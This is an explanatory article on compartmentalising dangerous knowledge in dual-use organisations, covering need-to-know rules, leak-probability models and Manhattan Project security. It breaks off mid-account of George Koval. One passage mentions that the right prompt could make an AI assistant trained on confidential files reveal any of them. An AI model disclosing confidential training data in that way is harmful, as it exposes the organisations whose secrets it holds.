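# Compartmentalisation of dangerous knowledge within organisations working on dual-use technology

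## What is compartmentalisation, and which knowledge is it meant to contain?

Compartmentalisation means dividing sensitive knowledge inside an organisation so that each person can reach only part of it. Each part, with its own list of authorised people, is called a compartment. Intelligence agencies and armed forces depend on this practice. It is also relevant to biological laboratories and developers of artificial intelligence (AI), because they too work on dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses.

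A hypothetical compartmentalised laboratory studies a dangerous virus to make a vaccine, but some of what it learns would also help someone start an outbreak. A technician prepares samples labelled only with code numbers. She knows the routine better than anyone, including which batches tend to fail, but not which strain she handles or why the sponsor wants it. The safety officer knows how the virus spreads, what the ventilation can cope with and whom to call after a spill, but not the results of the experiments. The director knows the purpose, the sponsor and the results, but could not do the bench work. Anyone who wanted to repeat the project would need knowledge from all three, and so, quite possibly, would anyone trying to work out what was about to go wrong.

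### Clearance and need-to-know

Clearance settles whether a laboratory trusts someone. Need-to-know is a separate rule under which people get information only if their task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. If a technician who has passed a background check asks for the file on a strain, the director may refuse while still trusting her, because she can prepare samples without it.

Governments have defined these tests precisely, and the American definitions are public. Under the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order on official secrets, a person may see classified information on three conditions: an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. Need-to-know is a determination that the person requires specific information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental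 function". A person therefore gets access to particular information for a particular job. A Top Secret clearance means that the state would trust its holder with secrets whose disclosure could do "exceptionally grave damage", but it does not by itself entitle the holder to read any of them. Agencies may waive need-to-know for historians and former presidents, but they must still take steps to safeguard the information.

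The separation is sharpest in special access programs, which are American government compartments with stricter rules than the ordinary levels of secrecy. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) lists clearance, need-to-know and eligibility for access as three criteria that a nominee must meet. Lack of need-to-know is a ground for refusal, and the official who refuses must record the reason. Some programs accept vetting done for another program, but only if the nominee also has a validated need to know; others accept no such transfer. Staff posted elsewhere for more than 180 days lose their access unless they need it at the new post, even if nobody suspects them of anything. An older Department of Defense manual also applied need-to-know inside the programs, so entry to a compartment did not give access to everything in it.

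The rule is awkward because someone who knows the secret must judge whether someone else needs to know it. The technician can hardly argue that the strain's file is relevant to her work when she does not know what it contains, and the director, who has never done her work, may not see the connection either.

### The working parts

A compartment needs an owner to decide what belongs in it and who has access. In the invented laboratory, this is the director. In the American government, the White House lets only a handful of very senior officials create special access programs. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level of secrecy will not protect it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small", and the agency head reviews each program every year.

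A compartment's owner keeps an access list. The Department of Defense allows its offices to tie places on the list to posts and to cap their number. Where they do, the security and computer staff who support the program also take up places. This makes sense because a system administrator who maintains a compartment's machines in practice has access to its contents. The same administrator often maintains machines for several compartments. System administrators, safety officers and senior managers hold cross-compartment roles, which bring together some of the knowledge that compartments are meant to separate.

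New members enter through a read-in, in which the organisation formally admits them and tells them what the compartment contains. The briefing comes last because it is itself a disclosure. At the Department of Defense, someone already inside the program makes the request and writes the justification, an official approves it, and the newcomer signs an agreement before being briefed. Anyone who refuses to sign is not admitted. When members leave, they return their material and are reminded that they must still keep the information secret.

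The White House requires each classified document to be marked with its classification level, who classified it, why, and when the secrecy should end. The markings must also indicate which portions are secret, which makes it possible to remove a sensitive paragraph and circulate the rest. Logs record who had access to what. The Department of Defense, for example, keeps a file on each person given access, covering their access requests, agreements, training, foreign travel and any inadvertent disclosures. Logs help investigators after a leak but don't stop it as it happens, and a short access list leaves investigators fewer people to question.

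Finally, a compartment needs a way to pass something useful outside. The safety officer needs a page on how the virus spreads and what kills it, not the experimental results. American intelligence agencies call such a reduced version a tearline, a portion of a report that gives its substance without identifying sensitive sources or methods. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out the procedure. The tearline must agree with the original report in its facts and judgements. An agency that wants one states the intended use and readers, and generally gets an answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. The originating agency must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal. Requesting a tearline is possible only for those who know enough to ask, and the directive partly addresses this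 by telling agencies to issue tearlines with threat reports as a general rule. But it also lets them leave out compartmented information, which may be what the outsider needs.

All these parts depend on the reader having a definite job. An AI assistant trained on an agency's files has no single job. Fortune (2026) described the resulting dilemma, in which the right prompt could extract any confidential file the system was trained on, but a system trained on too few files cannot do its work.

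### Four things an organisation can hide

The danger that compartments address is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogues such hazards but expressly leaves aside how common and serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard is not enough to justify restricting it.

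The catalogue helps to distinguish four things a laboratory might keep from its own staff: that a project exists, that its aim is feasible, how to achieve that aim, and the resulting material or file.

Knowing that a project exists can help an adversary, who must search among many possible ways of doing harm. News that a capable organisation is working on one of them shortens the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and it can arise even when all the relevant facts are already public. Clumsy concealment increases the hazard, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

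Knowing that a technology is feasible reveals less than knowing how to build it, but feasibility is harder to keep secret. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for the risk that a general idea can create even without a detailed specification. Sometimes demonstrating that something can be done is enough to encourage others to try. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 revealed that the American atomic project existed and that its aim was feasible. Until then, the project's head, General Leslie Groves, had allowed workers to learn only what their jobs required. Within a week, the government released an official history, the Smyth Report. It described the secret sites and the basic physical processes behind the weapons (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Security and Secrecy*, 2014), but knowing those processes is far from having a working design.

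The method and the material are both what Bostrom calls data hazards, such as a weapon blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but there is good reason to distinguish them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) compares a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI system, with algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve such systems. A thief with the weights can run the model at once. An insight gives the thief no model to run, but it can be used to improve one generation of models after another if the thief also has the computing power, data and engineers. An organisation can keep weights on a few guarded servers, whereas a single training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. The report therefore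 makes compartmentalisation the central principle of its five security levels for insights.

A person can also possess material without understanding it. The technician in the invented laboratory could carry a sample out of the building without knowing what it was. Keeping her ignorant would not prevent this, but locks, inventory counts and a second person in the room might.

Even when a secret is divided, someone may also be able to reconstruct it from pieces that reveal little separately, which is called aggregation. The White House allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals an association that none of the items does. An index, a project calendar or the access list itself can therefore be more sensitive than any single entry in it.

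### Tacit knowledge

Some knowledge is hard to pass on even without deliberate restrictions. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and by contact with others, and that written instructions do not convey. An experienced technician, for example, can tell from small signs that a batch is about to fail, but a written list of those signs would not make its reader a competent technician. A thief who copied every document in the laboratory would therefore still lack some of its knowledge. A rival who wants the rest needs the person who has it, and Bostrom lists headhunting among the ways firms acquire each other's knowledge.

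The same property makes it harder for the laboratory itself to pass on the skill. A second technician cannot learn it from a file and has to work alongside the first. If a compartment boundary separates them, the skill stays with one person and the laboratory loses it when she leaves.

Not everything in an expert's head is tacit, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, whose central mechanism is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An organisation that relies on tacit knowledge for protection has to check whether one competent person could explain each item to another.

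### Staff access and publication

Restricting what staff may learn is different from restricting what an organisation publishes. A company can publish nothing yet let every employee read everything, and the invented laboratory could publish its vaccine results in full while keeping the strain's file from most of its staff. The Department of Defense has a separate procedure for each restriction. A debriefing ends a person's access to a program, and anyone who later wants to publish must first obtain a security and policy review.

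Publishing a dangerous method is riskier than disclosing it through a read-in to one person whom the organisation has checked and who has signed an agreement, because publication reaches everyone and cannot be undone. A good argument against publishing the method therefore does not by itself justify hiding it from a colleague in the next laboratory, who may need it to do the work properly or to notice a mistake.

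### Four harms

Whether compartments work depends on the harm in question, and a measure that reduces one harm can increase another.

Theft by outsiders is the most familiar threat. A foreign intelligence service, criminal group or competitor may break into a computer or recruit an employee, and compartments limit how much it can learn from that one computer or employee.

Misuse by an insider is harder to prevent. An insider is anyone with authorised access, including contractors and administrators, who could misuse or disclose what they can reach. Compartments limit each insider to the information their job requires, but for someone whose role spans several compartments, that may be most of the project.

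It is unclear whether compartmentalisation makes accidents more or less likely. It leaves fewer people who can mishandle a hazard, but someone who would have recognised the danger may not have the information they need to do so. The White House allows an emergency exception, but it helps only once someone has noticed the danger. When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head may disclose secrets to people who are not eligible for them, but must limit both the information and the number of recipients to what is necessary.

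The remaining harm is misuse directed by the organisation's own leaders. If the director turned the vaccine project to a purpose the staff would refuse to serve, the compartments would help him, because nobody below him could see enough to object. American rules forbid officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and they limit need-to-know to lawful functions. But the executive branch judges its own compliance with both rules, so much depends on whether anyone outside the chain of command can inspect the work. Under an earlier Department of Defense instruction, eligible employees assigned audit, investigative or oversight duties for special access programs had a need to know because of those duties. The White House also gives the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, access to the programs. For extraordinarily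 sensitive programs, an agency head may restrict that access to the office's director alone.

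## How much does restricting access reduce the risk of a leak?

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of leaking it in any one year. A leak can be a deliberate disclosure, a sale to a rival or a laptop left on a train. The chance that one person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − p. If one person's leak makes nobody else's more or less likely, the chance that all N people keep it for T years is 1 − p multiplied by itself NT times. The chance of at least one leak is what remains:

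P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

In a hypothetical laboratory, all 1,000 staff know one dangerous method, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in any given year. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Over five years, each employee is 99.5% likely to keep the secret, but the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 99.3%. If only 50 people had learned the method, that chance would be 22%.

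The formula uses only the product of people and years, so for a given p the risk depends on the total person-years of knowing. At this value of p, a leak becomes more likely than not after about 693 person-years, which is eight months for 1,000 people and almost fourteen years for 50. Moderately trimming a long access list does little to reduce the risk. Halving the list from 1,000 people to 500 lowers the five-year risk only from 99.3% to 92%, whereas halving it from 100 to 50 lowers the risk from 39% to 22%.

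Staff turnover means that more people know the restricted information than the current access list shows, because those who leave still remember it after a debriefing ends their access. If the laboratory replaces ten of its 50 insiders each year, and those who leave are as likely to talk as those who stay, the five-year risk of a leak is 31% rather than 22%.

### Dividing the secret

The director could instead keep all 1,000 people and divide the method into ten parts, each known to a separate compartment of 100 people. Each compartment then has a 39% chance of leaking within five years. The chance that at least one leaks is still 99.3%, since the same 1,000 people are each as likely to talk as before, and on average about four of the ten will leak. But a leak from one compartment reveals only a tenth of the method. The chance that all ten leak, revealing the whole method, is about one in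 11,000.

However, an organisation also needs administrators to run its computers. Suppose that ten administrators have access to every compartment. The chance that at least one of them exposes the whole method is 4.9%, about 550 times the chance that all ten compartments leak separately. Dividing the method into twenty parts would make it even less likely that every compartment leaks separately, but it wouldn't change the 4.9%. Cutting the administrators from ten to one would reduce that risk to 0.5%, as would vetting all ten until each was a tenth as likely to leak. In either case, administrators would still account for almost all the risk of full exposure.

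Assigning each administrator to a single compartment works far better. The laboratory employs the same ten people, but the chance of full exposure falls to about 0.01%. But nobody can then cover for a sick colleague without gaining access to a second compartment. The same arithmetic applies to safety officers, auditors and senior managers, who are harder to confine to one compartment.

### When the assumptions fail

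The 0.009% figure depends heavily on the assumption that compartments leak independently, but colleagues share an employer, grievances and often a computer network. Suppose that in nine laboratories out of ten the staff are content and never leak, while in the tenth each person has a 1% chance of leaking every year. The average p is still 0.1%. A director who does not know which kind of laboratory he runs faces only a 10% chance of any leak, but a 9.4% chance that all ten compartments leak. Administrators contribute about 4%, so they are no longer the main danger. Cross-compartment roles are the main danger only when compartments would otherwise fail separately. A shared server or a collapse in morale can cause leaks from every compartment even if no administrator leaks.

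People also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 staff would never leak and the other ten each have a 10% chance of leaking per year. The average is again 0.1%, and the chance of at least one leak over five years is still over 99%. Cutting the list to 50 people chosen at random would leave a risk of about 19%, whereas identifying and excluding the ten would remove the risk and leave 990 people able to work. How much a short list helps therefore depends on how well the organisation can identify likely leakers. An organisation with reliable vetting can give more people access at the same risk than one whose vetting is mostly guesswork.

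Aggregation also weakens the division because an adversary may not need every part. An expert who has most of a method can often work out the rest. In the example, the chance that at least eight of the ten compartments leak is 1.1%. It rises to 5% for at least seven (about the same as the risk from the administrators), 35% for at least five and 82% for at least three. If a competent outsider could reconstruct the method from five parts, ten compartments may therefore give far less protection than their number suggests. However, someone must also bring the leaked parts together, so five that are spread among a journalist, two competitors and two former colleagues are less dangerous than five that reach the same intelligence service.

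If any one of the ten parts would enable serious harm, dividing the method does not reduce the risk, and the chance of a harmful leak is still the original 99.3%. The same applies to the project's existence, since people in every compartment know about it. If harm instead grows in proportion to the number of parts that leak, division reduces the expected harm by about 60%, which is useful but far less than the 0.009% figure suggested. In either case, a better design is to identify the most damaging part and give the fewest people access to it. If only ten of the 1,000 people know the critical step, the chance that they leak it within five years is 4.9%.

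### Estimating the leak rate

Everything so far rests on an invented p. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real one from secrets that came out. His purpose was to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have leaked long ago, but the method applies to any group with something to hide. For a group of constant size, he gives the chance of exposure within t years as

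L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and φ stands for the expected number of leaks per year. For small groups this agrees closely with the simpler formula. For large groups it gives lower figures, because φ can never exceed one leak a year however many people know. With the illustrative numbers for 1,000 people, it gives 96% instead of 99.3%.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA). The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available. The third was the use of unsound forensic evidence at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the date each scandal was exposed, and solved for p.

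| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.000409% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.000420% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

The highest estimate is about 60 times the lowest, and the illustrative 0.1% is four times the highest. For the undivided laboratory of 1,000 people, the lowest estimate gives a 2% risk of a leak over five years and the highest gives 71%. A director might reasonably leave the access list unchanged if the risk were 2%, but not if it were 71%.

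Grimes used the lowest p to calculate how many people can share a secret if the chance of exposure is to stay below 5%. The limit is about 2,500 people for five years, 1,257 for ten and 125 for a century. At the highest p, the same formula allows only about 42 people for five years. The limits are unreliable as rules of thumb because the sixtyfold spread in p makes them vary sixtyfold too.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. For groups that shrink over time, Grimes had used the current number of people as though it had applied from the start, so his curves showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling as members died. The chance that a secret has already leaked cannot fall. Readers objected within days, and one of them, Richard Tol, pointed out in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that survival models with changing probabilities dated from 1972. Grimes then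 published a *Correction* (2016), which adds up the risk over time:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt)

The results for groups of constant size did not change. For a single event whose participants then age and die, he replaced a limit of about 650 people with one of 1,328 for ten years. Under the corrected formula, an organisation that shortens its access list lowers the risk from that day on, provided that the people removed no longer pose a risk, but the risk it has already run stays in the total.

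Selection bias is a more serious problem, because Grimes could study only secrets that had been exposed. He acknowledged this might make p too high, but thought his generous head counts more than compensated. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that nobody can know this, because nobody can count the secrets that are still intact. If nine other programmes of the same size and age had stayed secret for every exposed one like PRISM, the chance of exposure at six years would be closer to 10% than 50%, and the estimate of p would be about seven times lower.

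Grimes's head counts, by contrast, lower his estimate of p. He used the NSA's entire staff, a modern figure for the officers of the whole Public Health Service and a modern estimate of the FBI's forensic staff. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher than his figure. Grimes presents the large counts as deliberate caution, since a larger N yields a smaller p. Hagen argues that the calculation measures the wrong thing, because an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its people know a secret or could discover it. The philosopher M. Dentith, whom Hagen cites, adds that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators but people who worked in or for the institutions and learned what others were doing. N should therefore include people placed to discover a secret as well as those officially told it, and a good access list would have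 to keep both numbers down.

Hagen also challenges the assumption that a single leak is enough. An AT&T technician publicly alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees revealed relevant information before PRISM became public, but these disclosures had little effect until someone produced documents. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, had tried several times before he succeeded. This objection is strong for scandals, where the public has to believe the leaker, but weaker for a dangerous technical method, which can do harm once one capable recipient has it and tests it.

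The motives for leaking also differ. All three scandals involved conduct that a decent colleague might want to stop. Staff at a laboratory making vaccines have less reason to talk on those grounds, but the laboratory may attract more bribery and professional spying. There is also little reason to expect p to stay the same over a career. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which restates the corrected model, describes the process as memoryless, so someone who has kept a secret for twenty years is exactly as likely to reveal it next year as someone who learned it yesterday. Real employees acquire debts, grudges and habits of discretion that could change how likely they are to talk. The three cases support the general point that large groups find it hard to keep secrets for decades, but they cannot be used to calculate the risk at a particular laboratory.

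### How many people should know?

The chance of a leak is lowest when nobody knows the secret, so it cannot by itself settle the length of an access list. The organisation also has to consider what people can do with the knowledge. If V(n) is the value of the work when n people know the secret, and D is the damage from a leak, the director wants the n that makes

V(n) − D × P(leak)

as large as possible. This has an odd consequence. In the example, admitting a fifty-first person raises the five-year risk by about 0.39 percentage points, while admitting a 1,001st raises it by about 0.003, because the secret has almost certainly leaked anyway. The calculation therefore tends to favour either a very short list or no restriction at all. It also makes each request to join a long list look harmless, although the list became long through such requests.

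Economists have studied this trade-off in firms that fear losing trade secrets when rivals hire their staff. Rønde (2001), in *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing*, finds that firms whose secrets have weak legal protection can profit from limiting the number of employees who share a secret, even if this makes the firm less productive. The gain is greatest when the lost productivity is small and competition is neither very tough nor very weak. A plausible reason is that a rival with the secret does little harm when competition is weak, while under very tough competition the firm has so much to lose that it will outbid the rival to keep the employee.

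Rønde also finds that a firm does better by giving employees different information than by giving some of them more than others, which supports separate compartments over giving a few people access to everything. Suppose that one employee knows a whole secret and has a 0.5% chance of leaking it over five years. If two employees each know half and leak independently at the same rate, the chance that both halves get out is 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%. This overstates the benefit, because a rival who wants the secret will target both people, but the rival still has to win over two people instead of one.

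Many firms are built the other way. Zabojnik (2002), in *A Theory of Trade Secrets in Firms*, assumes that each manager has access to the secrets of his own level and of every level below. If S₁ stands for the secrets of the lowest level, S₂ for those of the next, and so on, a manager at level j knows

S₁ + S₂ + … + Sⱼ

This is the opposite of need-to-know, under which rank gives no access. It gives every senior manager access across compartments. With four such managers above the ten compartments, the chance that at least one would expose the whole method within five years is 2%, or 6.8% if the ten administrators are included. Zabojnik examines how far a firm should accumulate and protect secrets and what it should pay at each level, but does not derive an ideal number of people with access. He finds that managers may have an incentive to overpay their subordinates and to protect the firm's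 secrets too much. If he is right, an owner who leaves the access rules to managers may get tighter rules than the business needs.

Employers can partly control p through pay. *Trade secret protection, multinational firms and international trade* (Klein, 2023) models firms that differ in how far they must expose employees to trade secrets, and that use incentives to stop those employees from misappropriating them. A firm that has to pay a premium to everyone who knows a secret has a financial reason to tell fewer people, in addition to the risk of a leak.

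Criminal organisations face a sharper version of the problem, since they cannot take a disloyal member to court. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to Organize Crime*, treat information as something that holds such a group together. Spreading it widely can make the group more efficient, in particular by building trust, but also leaves it more vulnerable to the police. Suppose that the police catch any given member with probability a, and that a captured member gives up everyone he can identify. Someone whom k others can identify is then exposed with probability

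1 − (1 − a)^(k + 1)

If a is 5%, a member whom nobody can identify runs a 5% risk. The risk rises to 9.75% if one partner can identify them, and to 43% if ten colleagues can.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac find that both small cells and hierarchies can be the best arrangement, depending on circumstances, and the arithmetic suggests why. In a group of separate pairs, one arrest exposes at most two people. If a single leader can identify everyone, each ordinary member runs the same 9.75% risk as in a pair, but the leader's arrest brings down the whole group. The hierarchy becomes attractive when the leader is much harder to catch. If his risk is 1%, each member's falls to about 6%. The model therefore supports having few links and running them through the people an adversary is least likely to reach, but it does not set a fixed number of people who should know. A lawful laboratory has contracts and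 courts, so it relies less on shared secrets to create trust, though its staff still have to know enough about one another's work to cooperate.

In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, unlike the simple leak model, the police can also choose where to look. A foreign intelligence service that knows how the invented laboratory is organised has little reason to approach its 1,000 compartment members at random when ten administrators have access to everything. If its efforts raised each administrator's yearly chance of leaking from 0.1% to 1%, the five-year risk of full exposure would rise from 4.9% to 39%.

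## What did compartments keep secret in the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is an unusually well-documented test of compartmentalisation. It employed tens of thousands of people across the United States, and its security officers recorded the leaks they found. Historians have since learned of many others that the officers missed.

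### From the 1940 rules to General Groves

Physicists were the first to restrict information about uranium fission, the splitting of atoms on which a bomb would depend. In 1939 refugee scientists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing on it. The colleagues declined at first, but a committee set up in April 1940 persuaded most of them to hold back sensitive papers. Restrictions inside the research programme followed in June, when the government's uranium committee became part of the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). According to the US National Counterintelligence Center's history *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the NDRC required its subcommittees to compartmentalise information strictly, classify all sensitive material and obtain a clearance for every employee. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which took over in November 1941,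 kept similar rules but applied them mainly to research groups.

The Army took over the project in the summer of 1942 and extended compartmentalisation to almost every part of it. Its regulations restricted information to those who needed to know it and, where possible, put staff in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. To limit what suppliers could learn, the Army also divided plant blueprints so that each recipient saw as little as possible of the whole, told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and instructed plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several firms.

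General Groves, an Army engineer who took charge of the project in September 1942, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He wrote after the war that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing ...". He thought the rule also improved efficiency, because it made people "stick to their knitting". In his view, the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy scientific curiosity. This second reason would justify restricting even people whom Groves trusted completely.

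Groves applied the rule even to officers, government officials and members of Congress. He could keep all of Congress uninformed only while the project used money already voted for the Army. By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives. Four senators received the same briefing in June. Most members of Congress continued to approve money for a project they knew nothing about. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a congressman who had heard rumours of waste, demanded to inspect the sites, and that May he and four others spent two days at Oak Ridge.

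### What workers at the plants knew

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the uranium for the bombs, and Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium. Most workers knew only about their own site, and generally did not know exactly what their plant made. At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, officials told employees a plausible but false story about the process and its product, so anyone who repeated it would have misled the listener. The officials warned employees that they were being told the story only to help them do their jobs.

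This ignorance made secrecy harder to teach. Instructors could not explain what the secrecy protected, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Ignorance could also endanger workers, as the physicist Richard Feynman found on a visit to Oak Ridge.

Compartments also separated laboratories that depended on each other. In June 1943 Groves met Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that benefited the work of both. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive questions, and anything the agreement did not cover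 needed special permission from Groves or his district engineer. Groves kept the ban on discussing production schedules, even though the bomb's designers needed to know when they would have the material for it. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* points out that this information was vital to Los Alamos.

### Why Los Alamos was more open

Groves originally planned to make Los Alamos a military laboratory and put its scientists in uniform. Many of the people Oppenheimer hoped to recruit objected strongly, and Groves gave way. Oppenheimer wanted scientists to talk freely inside the laboratory and accepted that this would mean tight controls on their contact with the outside. Los Alamos became, in effect, one large compartment, while the plants were divided into many small ones.

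By June 1943 Oppenheimer had settled the internal rules. Staff could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or maintain security more easily. The second reason implies that people who understand a secret are better at keeping it, the opposite of the reasoning at the plants. Group leaders could release specific information, division leaders could recommend anyone with a clearance for general access, and the library kept a list of those who had it. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, though it urged everyone to think before speaking.

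Los Alamos held a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly. Groves complained that the meetings discussed too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that they were good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientific staff but not others, such as technicians. This was an odd rule for a project run on need-to-know, because it admitted people by status rather than by what their work required. A technician struggling with a component might have had more use for a particular talk than a physicist from another division.

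Badge colours marked a similar distinction. Staff members, group leaders and other key people in the Technical Area wore one colour, which admitted them to certain areas, while junior technical staff, construction workers and clerks wore another. Guards at outlying test sites admitted only visitors whose name and badge number were on the site's own list, so they could enforce a compartment without knowing what was in it.

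A fence nine and a half feet high, topped with barbed wire and lit by 159 floodlights, enclosed the Technical Area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. Censors began reading private letters in December 1943, and until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the immediate vicinity only in an emergency. Security inside the fences was much looser. Night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away.

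### What the security officers found

Counterintelligence agents on the Manhattan Project handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. These totals come from the Army's official history of the project, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been inadvertent.

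Several of the cases in Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* involved carelessness. An engineer taking a highly secret file to Oak Ridge stopped at Penn Station in New York to telephone his wife, then caught his train without the file. A security agent found it at the information booth. A confidential secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that "the product" would soon end the war, then dropped the letter on a bus. She had learned a good deal about the project from the work that crossed her desk.

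Other cases began outside the project. At a dinner party in March 1945, a naval lieutenant wondered aloud when the United States would use the atomic bomb and mentioned that several thousand people were working on it in Tennessee. He told investigators that he had heard a lecture on atomic power at Harvard in 1942, had read speculative magazine articles and had assumed the rest. No access list could have prevented this aggregation of information from outside the project. Ministers in the South also alarmed security officers by preaching about uranium-235, but agents traced the sermons to a harmless religious pamphlet.

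The total of 1,500 is therefore a poor measure of the harm, although it suggests how often people slip up. If the project employed 100,000 people on average over the two years or so that the count covers, there was about one case a year for every 130 employees (0.75%). That is roughly thirty times the highest leak rate that Grimes derived from exposed scandals, but the Army counted even a dropped letter that reached a security officer as a leak, while Grimes counted only exposures that revealed a whole scandal.

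The New York Times article that Batvinis (2014) reproduces in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* refers to 200 acts of sabotage and 100 confirmed cases of espionage, but the official history described both as suspected. The National Counterintelligence Center found no proven sabotage by enemy agents. When someone drove nails through the covering of vital cables at Oak Ridge, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. Rust and dirt caused the failure of the first great magnets in the electromagnetic plant, which had also prompted an investigation.

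The official history's worst misjudgement was its claim that prompt action in each espionage case had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, dates this belief to 1944, but it probably lasted longer. Groves commissioned the history only late that year, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, and its security volume includes the dinner party of March 1945. The article reproduced by Batvinis dates the volume to December 1945.

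That article also describes officials as unaware that the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, was determined to steal the project's secrets. The record of investigations contradicts this. From February 1943, the Army and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) knew that Soviet officials were getting information from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, California. The laboratory dismissed the employees responsible, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless postings where it could watch them. In April 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet agent, a trained engineer, with several contacts at the Chicago laboratory. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, he had by then sent considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York. The official confidence was therefore hard to justify even given only the espionage the Army knew about, and it could not account for spies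 nobody had detected.

### What the spies could pass on

Security forces at Los Alamos caught no spies during the war, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015), although at least three were working there. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, had volunteered to help Soviet intelligence in 1941. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) describes how he passed on detailed information about weapon design while working in the Theoretical Division. He confessed in January 1950. Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers him by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

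Stricter compartments might not have stopped Fuchs. A theorist working on the bomb's design needs to know much of it, so even under Groves's rule he would have learned a great deal of what he passed on. He could also have learned about other divisions' work from the colloquium and the open documents, but it is unclear how much he did.

Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. He supplied information on implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb, and on other aspects of design. His material was less detailed than Fuchs's but valuable as confirmation. Wellerstein explains that Soviet officials did not entirely trust what their spies sent, and that a second source who had no contact with the first made deception less likely. The openness of Los Alamos may have mattered more in Hall's case, since it allowed a very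 junior physicist to learn about work beyond his own.

David Greenglass, an Army machinist who also worked on implosion, sent information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Because he was a machinist, the compromise with Groves presumably kept him out of the colloquium. He had narrower access than the two physicists, but he could still report what he learned from his own job, and need-to-know rules could not have restricted him further without stopping that work.

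In August 1944 the Army sent George Koval, who never worked at Los Alamos, to Oak Ridge as a health physics officer responsible for monitoring radiation across the site. In the summer of 1945 he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, which prepared polonium for the trigger of the plutonium bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James A. Schoke's Interview (2014)*, Schoke, who invented radiation instruments for the project, remembered training Koval at the Dayton laboratory.

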